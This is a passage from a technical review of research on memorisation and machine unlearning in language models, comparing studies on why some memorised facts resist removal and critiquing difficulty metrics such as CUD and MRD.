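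Eichin and colleagues take this as evidence that much memorisation happens early, at about the same time as the model learns basic grammar. But a passage that occurs five times at random points in training has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1%. The early gap for rare passages therefore probably exists because they were easier to predict, not because the model had already memorised them. This explanation is compatible with the finding that later checkpoints memorise more of a newly inserted passage.

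The study's evidence on forgetting comes from splitting each training update into parts, such as the part due to the passage itself and the part due to other texts. Each part changes the loss on the passage by

$$\Delta L = -\lVert \Phi \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u)$$

Here *Φ* is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the update, and *u* is the part of the update being considered, which training subtracts from the weights. The cosine measures how closely the directions of *Φ* and *u* match. If *Φ* has length 2 and *u* has length 0.1, a cosine of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.06. An equally large update from another text, with a cosine of −0.01, raises the loss by 0.002, so thirty such updates would cancel the reduction.

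For most of training, the cosine between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, around 0.25 for rare memorised passages and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorised. Updates from other texts opposed the frequent passages, especially in the lowest four layers, but had almost no average effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model must keep relearning frequent passages, while rare ones last because updates from other texts barely change the relevant directions.

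Near-copies could also explain the second result. The study counted only exact repeats, but much apparently rare memorised text is a template or a variant of something common. An average effect of zero could mean that some texts strengthen the model's memory of such a passage while others weaken it. The measurements are also approximate, because the researchers simulated the updates from saved checkpoints without the optimiser's stored state.

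The updates from training on a passage lined up with that passage most strongly in the MLP layers, which fits the view that these layers store much of the text and attention mainly helps retrieve it.

### Why larger models keep rare material

The erosion in the lower layers was weaker in larger Pythia models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on competition for space. In its simplified model, each task consists of features, and a feature's value is its strength multiplied by how often the task occurs. A network with room for *n* features ends up with the *n* most valuable ones.

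Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives the first four features values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. A rare task makes up the other 5%, and its first feature has a strength of 1, so its value is 0.05. A network with room for only four features would never retain any of the rare task, however long it trained. A network with room for five could keep the first rare feature. Larger networks also fit the common tasks more fully, which leaves less error to drive updates that overwrite the rare task's features.

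Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted examples of invented tasks into their training data. In one task, the model had to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions. Longer gaps between batches of examples led to a higher final loss, even when the total number of examples was the same, so the models were losing some of what they had learned between exposures. When 100 examples arrived every 100 batches, larger models retained more.

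The researchers then looked at neurons that the task used, and compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine between the two averaged 0.10 and varied widely, so ordinary text kept disturbing those neurons. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine averaged almost exactly zero and varied much less.

A model can learn rules for these tasks but not for an arbitrary phone number, so they are indirect evidence about memorised passages. But weaker interference would help explain why larger models memorise more. It could also make a rare item easier to delete selectively, because fewer other texts would depend on the same directions, though neither study tested this.

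### Do models store fine-tuned facts like pretrained ones?

In many unlearning tests, researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove some of them, which avoids uncertainty about what the model saw in pretraining. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and MUSE, two widely used benchmarks, test only knowledge gained through fine-tuning. Results from these benchmarks apply to facts learned in pretraining only if models store both kinds of knowledge similarly.

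Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that models can struggle to use facts they learned through fine-tuning. They taught models unfamiliar biomedical and academic facts, for example that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. They then asked the models to combine two facts, for instance to name the drug that targets a gene expressed in the embryo. They also copied the model's internal vector for the first item from one layer to another and checked whether the answer improved. The table shows accuracy on the biomedical facts, in per cent.

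| Model | Single trained fact | Two facts combined | Combined, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

The most useful vectors came from early or late layers and helped when copied into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning stores facts where the model can recite them but its middle layers cannot use them for reasoning. The last column is an upper limit because it uses the layers that worked best. In Qwen-2.5-7B, copying a vector for an unrelated fact gave 19.4%, so having the right information matters. But asking that model to reason step by step gave 39.0%, which suggests it could often use the facts once it had written them out.

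A training method based on this diagnosis also supports it. The method pushes the middle layer's vector towards the later layer's during fine-tuning. Accuracy on combined questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models, with no loss of recall. Pretrained facts may show the same pattern when a question requires two of them, but Dai and colleagues did not run the copying experiment on such facts.

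New facts may also move as training continues. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracked the circuits for new facts during continued pretraining. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), middle and deep layers first learn to extract a fact, and lower layers later learn to add information about its subject. Facts related to what the model already knows are integrated into its circuits more efficiently. Brief fine-tuning on isolated, invented facts might therefore end before the lower layers have learned their part.

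The wording of the training text also affects unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on invented biographies in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. Facts were harder to unlearn when the model had seen each in three paraphrases instead of one. Paraphrasing only the facts to be kept made unlearning easier, and so did paraphrasing everything. Part of the effect may come from repetition, because three paraphrases are also three texts about the same fact.

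Mixing facts in one paragraph had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues scored each removal method by how much other knowledge survived as the target facts were removed, with 0.5 meaning that both were lost at the same rate. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when the training text gave each fact separately. When a paragraph combined a man's job, birthplace and children, and only one of these facts was to be removed, nearly every score was close to 0.5. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, as did removing one fact when each had its own sentence.

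Pretraining text often mixes several facts in one paragraph, which suggests that real facts should be harder to remove than invented ones that a model learned separately. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that process both images and text lost knowledge of invented people and landmarks, which had been added by fine-tuning, much faster during unlearning than knowledge of real ones. This does not show that the models stored the two kinds of knowledge in different places, since real celebrities and landmarks also appear far more often and in more contexts. But it means that a method can pass a test on invented facts largely by reversing the recent fine-tuning, which would not help remove a fact the model learned in pretraining.

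## Do circuits predict which memorised items are hard to unlearn?

Some items in a forget set disappear after a few steps of unlearning, while others survive the same treatment. If researchers could tell them apart in advance, they could choose a suitable method for each item and would be less likely to overrate a method tested on easy items. Most explanations of difficulty concern the data, such as how often a fact occurs in training. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding Unlearning Difficulty*, instead try to predict difficulty from the circuit the model uses for each item. They report that hard items depend on deeper and more diffuse pathways. Their paper came out in January and appeared at a conference in July as *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*.

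### Frequent facts

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested whether frequent facts are harder to remove. The researchers trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birthday, university and employer. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the others. The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, and the models could then answer most questions about the rest. They then applied unlearning to the answers to questions about one detail, such as the employer, for either the frequent or the infrequent group.

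After gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups, so by this measure the frequent facts were just as easy to remove. But the model could still complete the same details in biographies, about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group. Larger models also failed the questions but could complete even more of the biographies. Training the models to answer "I don't know" instead left biography completion at 98% or more for both groups, so this method changed little except the answers to questions.

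The extra copies of each biography used different wording, so repetition and paraphrasing increased together, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, where infrequent facts were easier to remove. They measured frequency by counting how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the training data, and compared groups whose median counts differed by a factor of at least 100. Even when the model stopped giving the right answer to questions about frequent facts, it was still about as accurate as before at judging whether a proposed answer was true.

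### Memorised examples and similar examples

Other evidence comes from image classifiers. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, compared each unlearned classifier with one retrained without the forget set, using the score

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - d_f)(1 - d_r)(1 - d_t)$$

Here $d_f$, $d_r$ and $d_t$ are the differences in accuracy between the two classifiers on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. A perfect match scores 1, and differences of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 give a score of 0.84.

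One experiment used forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high memorisation, as measured by the counterfactual definition. Most unlearning methods scored worse on highly memorised images. Methods that train the classifier to give the forget set wrong labels scored well on these images, which a classifier retrained without them would often get wrong too. They scored badly on the least memorised images, which a retrained classifier would still get right. Leaving the original classifier unchanged scored well on those images.

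Zhao and colleagues also measured how thoroughly the forget set and retain set mix in the classifier's internal representations:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{var}(R) + \text{var}(S)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu_R - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_S - \mu \rVert^2\right)}$$

*R* and *S* are the retain and forget sets, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are their average representations, and *μ* is the average over both. The score is high when each set is widely scattered and the two sets' averages are close together. Every method did worse when the score was high. Relabelling got worse by the most, probably because training the classifier to give one image a wrong label also changes the labels it gives to similar images in the retain set.

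*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* tested the effect of such mixing in six 254-million-parameter language models trained on Wikipedia. For part of the training, biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer. The longer this lasted, the more the model separated biology from other subjects. With two unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other text as the least separated one, at the same level of forgetting. With a third method, the advantage was small. How hard something is to unlearn therefore depends partly on how the model represents its data.

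The results on frequency and memorisation seem to conflict, but Zhao and colleagues studied the removal of examples, while Krishnan and colleagues studied the removal of facts. When thousands of documents name a country's capital, each document has low counterfactual memorisation, so unlearning any one of them requires almost no change to the model, but unlearning the fact that they share is very hard. A measure of difficulty that works for one kind of removal may therefore fail for the other.

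### How the circuit score works

Cheng and colleagues worked mainly with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Its standard forget set contains 400 of them. The model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on the benchmark. They calculate their Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) score as follows:

1. They run an unlearning method called GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. An optimisation procedure searches for items whose loss is high afterwards, which become the easy anchors, and items whose loss stays low, which become the hard anchors. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and keep the items that every run selects.
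2. They return to the original model and use EAP-IG to extract one circuit for the easy anchors, one for the hard anchors and one for each item they want to score.
3. They write each circuit as a list with a 1 for every edge it contains and a 0 for every other edge. They then calculate how similar the item's list is to the easy anchor's ($s_E$) and to the hard anchor's ($s_H$).
4. They combine the two similarities:

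$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

The score is 0 if the item's circuit is identical to the easy anchor's and 1 if it is identical to the hard anchor's. Two 100-edge circuits that share 80 edges have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If an item has $s_E$ = 0.8 and $s_H$ = 0.6, its score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, which puts it on the easier side.

The score is relative, so it doesn't show how closely an item's circuit resembles either anchor. A score of 0.5 can mean that the circuit closely resembles both anchors (similarities of 0.9 and 0.9) or hardly resembles either (0.1 and 0.1).

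The printed formula for choosing the hard anchors must also be incomplete. It minimises the sum of the selected items' losses plus a penalty for selecting more of them, so the smallest total would come from selecting nothing. The actual procedure presumably also controls the number of items. Finding the anchors took about an hour for the standard forget set, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set.

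### Does the score pick out hard items?

Cheng and colleagues used the score to build new forget sets of easy and hard items, then ran the same unlearning methods on each. The table shows unlearning efficacy (higher is better), which is 100 minus the percentage ROUGE overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Unlearning method | Standard forget set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
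| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

The average changes come from these four methods, although the paper's introduction attributes them to five. The hard set was clearly harder to unlearn under all four. Unlearning it also reduced performance on the retain set slightly more, to an average of 64.3, compared with 66.7 for the standard set and 68.0 for the easy one.

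The easy set was only slightly easier than the standard one, and under UNDIAL the difference was 0.3 points. This is odd because scores in the standard set are distributed much like those in the whole dataset, so the easy and hard sets should differ from it by similar amounts. Measured unlearning may have a ceiling, since even a wrong answer usually shares some common words with the right one. If not, the score seems better at finding hard items than easy ones.

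A larger problem is that the paper's table gives only one efficacy figure for the model before unlearning, 22.0. Measured from that figure, efficacy on the standard set rose by an average of 35.8 points. If the model knew the hard items better from the start, and their efficacy began at 8, the same rise would take it to 43.8, almost exactly the observed average for the hard set. In that case, the score would identify items that the model had memorised more exactly, but the results wouldn't show that those items resist unlearning more than the others. Separate starting figures for the easy and hard sets would settle this.

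The paper also leaves unclear which model each run started from. Its appendix lists an "original" model for each method, but the models' names indicate that they had already unlearned the standard forget set. This could be a labelling mistake. If it isn't, the runs on the new sets started from models that had already been through one round of unlearning.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on language models that recommend films, using 500 examples of users' preferences from the MovieLens dataset, and found larger differences. With GPT-2, average efficacy was 76.6 on the standard set, 56.2 on the hard set and 83.5 on the easy set. With Llama 3, the figures were 78.2, 58.3 and 83.7. For GPT-2, performance on retained data fell from 69.2 with the standard set to 53.3 with the hard set. The paper gives the same standard-set figure of 69.2 for Llama 3, which is an unlikely coincidence for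 two such different models and may be a copying error.

All of these tests use only the original kind of question. In the biography experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, frequent and infrequent facts would have appeared equally easy to remove on such a test, and the difference showed up only on the completion test. A low CUD score might likewise identify answers that are easy to suppress, whether or not the underlying facts are easy to erase.

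### Deeper edges

Cheng and colleagues compared how often each edge appeared in the circuits of easy and hard items. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, and "m2→m5" means the edge from the MLP in layer 2 to the MLP in layer 5. The table gives some of the edges with the largest differences, with the percentage of circuits in each group that contain them.

| Edge | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
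| m2→m5 | 57.3 | 34.6 |
| m2→m6 | 46.6 | 22.6 |
| input→m0 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| m6→m12 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| m9→logits | 20.0 | 36.0 |
| m10→logits | 37.3 | 45.3 |

Both groups use all of these edges and differ only in how often, although the paper's heading describes the edges as unique to one group or the other. More than half of the hard items use the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and more than a third of the easy items use the edge from layer 10 straight to the logits.

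These percentages seem to come from a small number of circuits. Each is a multiple of 1/75, allowing for rounding down, so each group probably contained 75 circuits. If so, m6→m12 appeared in 10 easy circuits and 23 hard ones. For an edge chosen in advance, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. But these are the largest gaps in a graph whose edge numbers run past 383,000, so any one of them could be a coincidence.

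The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single edge. All ten edges listed as typical of easy items end at layer 8 or earlier, while nine of the ten typical of hard items end at layer 10 or later. However, the edges in a list are not independent observations. Four of the easy edges start from the same MLP layer, and an item whose circuit includes one of them may be more likely to include the others.

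Cheng and colleagues also describe the pathways for hard items as longer. A list of edges is not enough to show this, because a path's length depends on how the edges connect. The edge m9→logits skips the last six layers, so a path that uses it may have fewer steps than one that passes through each layer.

### More diffuse circuits

The claim that hard circuits are more diffuse is based on a histogram of how many circuits each edge appears in. A few edges recurred very often among easy items, while the distribution for hard items was flatter, with rarely used edges making up more of the total. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). Cheng and colleagues infer that unlearning an easy item requires disrupting only a few dominant edges, whereas a hard item is represented redundantly across many components.

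The histogram does not directly show that individual hard items have more diffuse circuits, because it combines the circuits of many items. Suppose ten easy items all use the same five edges, while ten hard items each use five edges that no other item uses. The easy group's histogram has five tall bars and the hard group's has fifty short ones, yet every circuit has five edges. A flatter histogram could therefore mean that hard items' circuits share fewer edges, even if each is as compact as an easy item's. To test whether individual circuits are more diffuse, researchers would have to compare how many edges each item needs to reach the same faithfulness.

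If an item's pathway has many redundant parts, an unlearning edit has to change all of them. If few other items use the pathway, an edit aimed at it might remove the item with little damage elsewhere. But if a method updates the model on the whole forget set at once, the updates for the other items would do less to remove this one.

### Does the score come before unlearning?

To choose the anchors for CUD, Cheng and colleagues have to run unlearning repeatedly and see which items survive. They can then score other items without further runs. They present CUD as a measure that works before any unlearning takes place, but this is true only of the scoring. CUD could still save time if the same anchors worked for many forget sets.

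It also risks circularity. The hard anchors are items that GradDiff failed to remove. The researchers extracted the hard anchor circuit from these items, so the items' own circuits will tend to resemble it. If the hard set includes the anchors, it is hard partly because it contains items already known to resist removal. A fairer test would exclude the anchors and all other questions about the same authors.

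Those other questions matter because the score may partly depend on which author a question is about. Cheng and colleagues listed the most common words and word pairs in the anchors to check that the circuits did not just reflect vocabulary. They saw no common topic in either list and concluded that vocabulary was not responsible. But most of the word pairs are names, with "Hsiao Yun" and "Elvin Mammadov" prominent among the easy anchors and "Kalkidan Abera" and "Hina Ameen" among the hard ones. Two questions about the same author might well have similar circuits because they contain the same name. If the facts about Kalkidan Abera happen to be hard to unlearn, a new question about her would get a high score whether or not deep edges make facts hard to unlearn.

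Other checks support the score. It has almost no correlation with text length (−0.02). The hard set remained much harder than the standard one when the researchers replaced cosine similarity with each of two other measures, with average efficacy of 45.0 and 47.2 instead of 43.7. When they chose the anchors with UNDIAL instead of GradDiff, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones. This is fairly high but leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, so the choice of unlearning method affects which items count as hard.

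In TOFU, the model sees each question and answer equally often during fine-tuning, so differences in frequency cannot easily explain why some are harder to remove. But the model learns all of these facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *PULSE* found that, in models that process text and images, unlearning pretrained knowledge damaged general abilities far more than unlearning fine-tuned knowledge did.

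### A rival measure

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measure difficulty without circuits or anchors. They start from an analogy with mild brain injuries, which tend to spare long-term memories. They add small random changes to all of a model's weights and measure how much the probability of a text changes. Their Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) is

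$$\text{MRD}(x) = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_{\delta} \sum_t \frac{P_t(\theta) - P_t(\theta + \delta)}{P_t(\theta)} \right|$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *δ* for the random change and $P_t$ for the log-probability of token *t*. Despite the name, a low MRD means the text is hard to remove. Suppose a text has one token with a log-probability of −0.50. If the random changes lower it to −0.51 on average, the MRD is 0.02. If they lower it to −0.55, the MRD is 0.1, and the text should be easier to unlearn.

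Feng and colleagues tested this on a very small sample of ten items from TOFU and ten from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using models with 7 billion parameters. Items with a lower MRD took more updates to unlearn, and the order was broadly the same for several unlearning methods. In larger groups of TOFU items, frequent and highly probable texts had lower MRDs, while texts with rare words or complicated sentences had higher ones.

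The theoretical explanation for the effect of probability does not work as stated. It assumes that a high $P_t$ in the denominator makes the MRD small. But $P_t$ is a logarithm, so it gets closer to zero as the probability rises, and dividing by it makes the result larger unless the change in the numerator also shrinks. The measured pattern may be real, but it needs a different explanation.

Cheng and colleagues compared CUD and MRD on TOFU, converting MRD to 1 − MRD/2 so that a higher number meant a harder item on both scales. The correlation was −0.27. They conclude that MRD reflects sensitivity to small changes in the weights, while CUD reflects the mechanism behind the prediction.

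At least one of the two measures probably works poorly on TOFU. If both predicted how hard an item is to unlearn, their rankings should agree at least somewhat, whatever the measures are based on, but the rankings are weakly negatively correlated. Feng and colleagues counted the updates needed to reach a threshold, while Cheng and colleagues measured what remained after a fixed amount of unlearning. That difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because an item that needs more updates should also have more left after a fixed number of them. A direct comparison would use each measure to select a hard set of the same size and run the same unlearning methods on both sets.

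Cheng and colleagues also argue that MRD is meaningful only if researchers recalculate it as unlearning proceeds. Feng and colleagues do update it when choosing which items to unlearn next, but their definition and test of difficulty need only the original model. MRD therefore requires no unlearning beforehand, unlike the other measure.

### Is difficulty the same for every method?

Cheng and colleagues found consistent results across four methods, so they described the difficulty that CUD measures as independent of the method. But all four train the model away from its original answers in broadly similar ways. A wider range of methods might give a different ranking, since relabelling reversed the effect of memorisation in image classifiers, and training a model to say "I don't know" removed the effect of frequency.

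Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found such a reversal when they tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books and of US senators from four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each subject, they drew a network linking people and things that appear together in the source text, then scored each prompt by how well connected its names are. Each name adds $0.85^h$ to the score, where *h* is its distance in the network from the nearest central figure. A prompt that names Harry Potter, who is a central figure, and a character two links from the nearest central figure scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

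Before unlearning, the models answered well-connected prompts more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The researchers then applied two unlearning methods. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the original ones. After WHP, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, so well-connected facts were more likely to survive. The second method combines gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's other outputs stable. After this second method, the correlation was negative for every model and both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25, so well-connected facts were less likely to survive.

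Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to name more of the people involved without changing the question. This raised accuracy on poorly connected prompts from 11% to 69% after WHP, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. They interpret this as evidence that the two methods act on the model's knowledge differently. There may be a simpler explanation, since the rewriting changed the prompt and not the stored fact. The extra names could hint at an answer that WHP had suppressed without removing. After gradient ascent on text full of the same names, they could instead make the model suppress the answer more strongly. Under either explanation, the same fact can be hard to remove with one method and easy with another.

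These scores come from networks of names in text, not from circuits, so they do not directly contradict the CUD results. But they make it less plausible that a single number could describe an item's difficulty for every method. Running WHP on the easy and hard sets that CUD selects would test this directly.

### A follow-up, and a missing experiment

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, used the easy and hard sets again. They unlearned the same set twice with different random seeds, trained a smooth curve between the two resulting sets of weights, and evaluated 16 models along it. If a model between the endpoints forgets less well than the worse endpoint, the difference is called a barrier. They expected larger barriers for items that are harder to unlearn.

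The largest barrier was 18.5 for the hard set, 18.1 for the standard set and 10.3 for the easy set. The hard set is almost the same as the standard one and the easy set is much lower, which is the opposite of the result for unlearning efficacy. It is also doubtful that barriers measure difficulty. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 to 2.9 as the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the data, but Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning got worse. Because the size of the forget set affects the barrier so strongly, comparing the easy and hard sets is informative only if they contain the same number of items.

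Another result from that study suggests that difficulty may depend on what is being removed. When Cheng and Amiri moved the weights gradually from the original model to an unlearned one, the model stopped reciting the text verbatim before it lost the knowledge the text contained. An item whose wording is easy to remove could therefore still contain knowledge that is hard to remove.

None of these experiments changes the deep edges. *CURE* (2026), by some of the same researchers, comes closer by dividing a recommendation model's circuits into modules with different functions and using these to guide unlearning. But it is designed to reduce conflicts between forgetting and retaining, and does not test whether depth makes an item hard to remove.

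To test that, researchers could match easy and hard items on their loss before unlearning and on how often they appeared in the training data. They could then apply the same number of updates to each item, only to early layers in one run and only to late layers in another. If depth protects the hard items, late updates should remove them about as easily as early updates remove the easy ones. If the hard items survive both runs, their deep edges probably reflect some other difference.

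## Does depth protect information, or do redundancy and overlap?

The deep, diffuse circuits that Cheng and colleagues found for hard items are compatible with at least three explanations of why information survives unlearning:

- Late components turn information into an answer, so an edit to them may block the answer and leave the information in earlier layers. If so, edits to the layers that supply the information should last, while edits to late layers should fail when the prompt changes.
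- Backup pathways may compensate for damage. Disabling the main pathway should then have little effect until researchers disable the backups too.
- The weights that hold the item may also serve abilities that the model has to keep. The item should then be easy to remove, but only at the cost of those abilities.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* has the most direct evidence on depth. Guo, Syed and colleagues used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with two sets of facts: the sports of 1,567 athletes, and CounterFact, a varied collection made for testing edits.

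They retrained only selected parts of each model and compared two ways of selecting them. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, picks the components with the greatest effect on the answer. The other method picks the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For the athletes, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose quickly, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. For CounterFact, the researchers first found the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLP layers that most affected the answer through those components.

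The table shows the results of trying to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns of figures show how often (%) the model still gave the correct sport for these athletes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | Accuracy on other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
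| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After edits guided by attribution patching, the models never gave the answer when prompted with the original wording, but they still chose it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers generalised best. Training the whole model, without localising, came fairly close and did better than output tracing, the group of methods that includes attribution patching.

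Information in early layers can survive an edit to a late layer. Suppose an early MLP layer writes a signal of 5 for basketball at a player's name, and later components turn this into the answer. A late edit could add −8 to the logit for "basketball" whenever the prompt ends in "plays the sport of", which leaves −3. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to output a letter instead, so the −8 may not apply, and other components can still use the signal. A little retraining could also restore the answer for every player at once, because it only has to cancel the shared −8.

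Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports they associated with 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is no better than guessing among three sports.

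However, edits to the whole model or to randomly chosen parts of it resisted retraining almost as well as edits to the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the answers returned after any method, so that test could not distinguish between the methods. The evidence against output tracing is therefore stronger than the evidence that lookup layers are the best place to edit.

Probes gave a similar result. After output-traced edits, a probe could still recover the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Probe accuracy was much lower after edits to the lookup layers, but this evidence is partly circular because the researchers had used probes to choose those layers.

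It is also uncertain whether output tracing fails because it selects late components. On CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the later MLP layers, which write the answer, but only 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36% respectively, so it didn't favour the later layers.

### Layers 0 to 5 of OLMo

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, also targeted early layers. They entered a competition whose organisers had fine-tuned OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorise documents and fictional personal details. They chose layers 0 to 5 using causal tracing on 125 questions about those details, then raised the loss on the forget set while penalising any increase on the retain set.

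The table compares different choices of weights in the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. All figures are percentages. Recitation measures overlap with the original text. MMLU was about 51% before unlearning.

| Weights trained | Forget set: recitation | Forget set: correct answers | Retain set: correct answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Layers 0–5 | 23.7 | 14.7 | 94.6 | 41.0 |
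| Layers 0–5, attention only | 54.2 | 61.4 | 95.8 | 47.2 |
| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 46.7 | 29.2 | 83.9 | 47.7 |

Training the early layers removed most of the targeted answers and preserved the retain set far better than training every layer. The comparison does not include late layers alone, so the advantage could come from changing fewer weights rather than from changing early ones.

Editing early layers can also harm a model's general performance. In the competition, the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Agrawal and Huang attribute this to overfitting on a larger set of examples. The smaller model kept about 90% of its MMLU score, but it had started at about 27%, which was already near chance.

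### Components that compensate for each other

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for part of what a model loses after researchers disable an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the answer's logit and ΔDE is the change in the disabled component's direct effect, meaning what it adds to that logit itself.

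Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of "Italy", and component B adds nothing while A works but adds 2 when A is disabled. Disabling A lowers the logit by only 1, so the self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. Disabling B alone has no effect, but disabling both lowers the logit by 3. An unlearning method that removed only A would leave two thirds of the support for the answer in place.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair during fact recall. Using 1,209 CounterFact prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered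 it less after the replacement.

The MLP layers can respond this way without a second copy of the fact. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which component P adds 1 to a logit and component N reacts to P by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Disabling P also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the self-repair is 0.7. The score is high even though nothing has replaced P and neither component now supports the answer.

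Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads in several models, mostly on ordinary text from the Pile. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens. Some of it came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains. A 2% increase would raise a logit of 15 by 0.3, even if no second component stored the answer.

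### Backup or released opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the disabled one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured what other units contributed:

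$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *λ* is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal that goes with the opposite verdict. If a unit has an *own* value of 0.2 and *γ* is −1, it contributes −0.8 normally and 0.2 when the signal is neutral. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, even though the increase looks like compensation for the lost signal. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not apply more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

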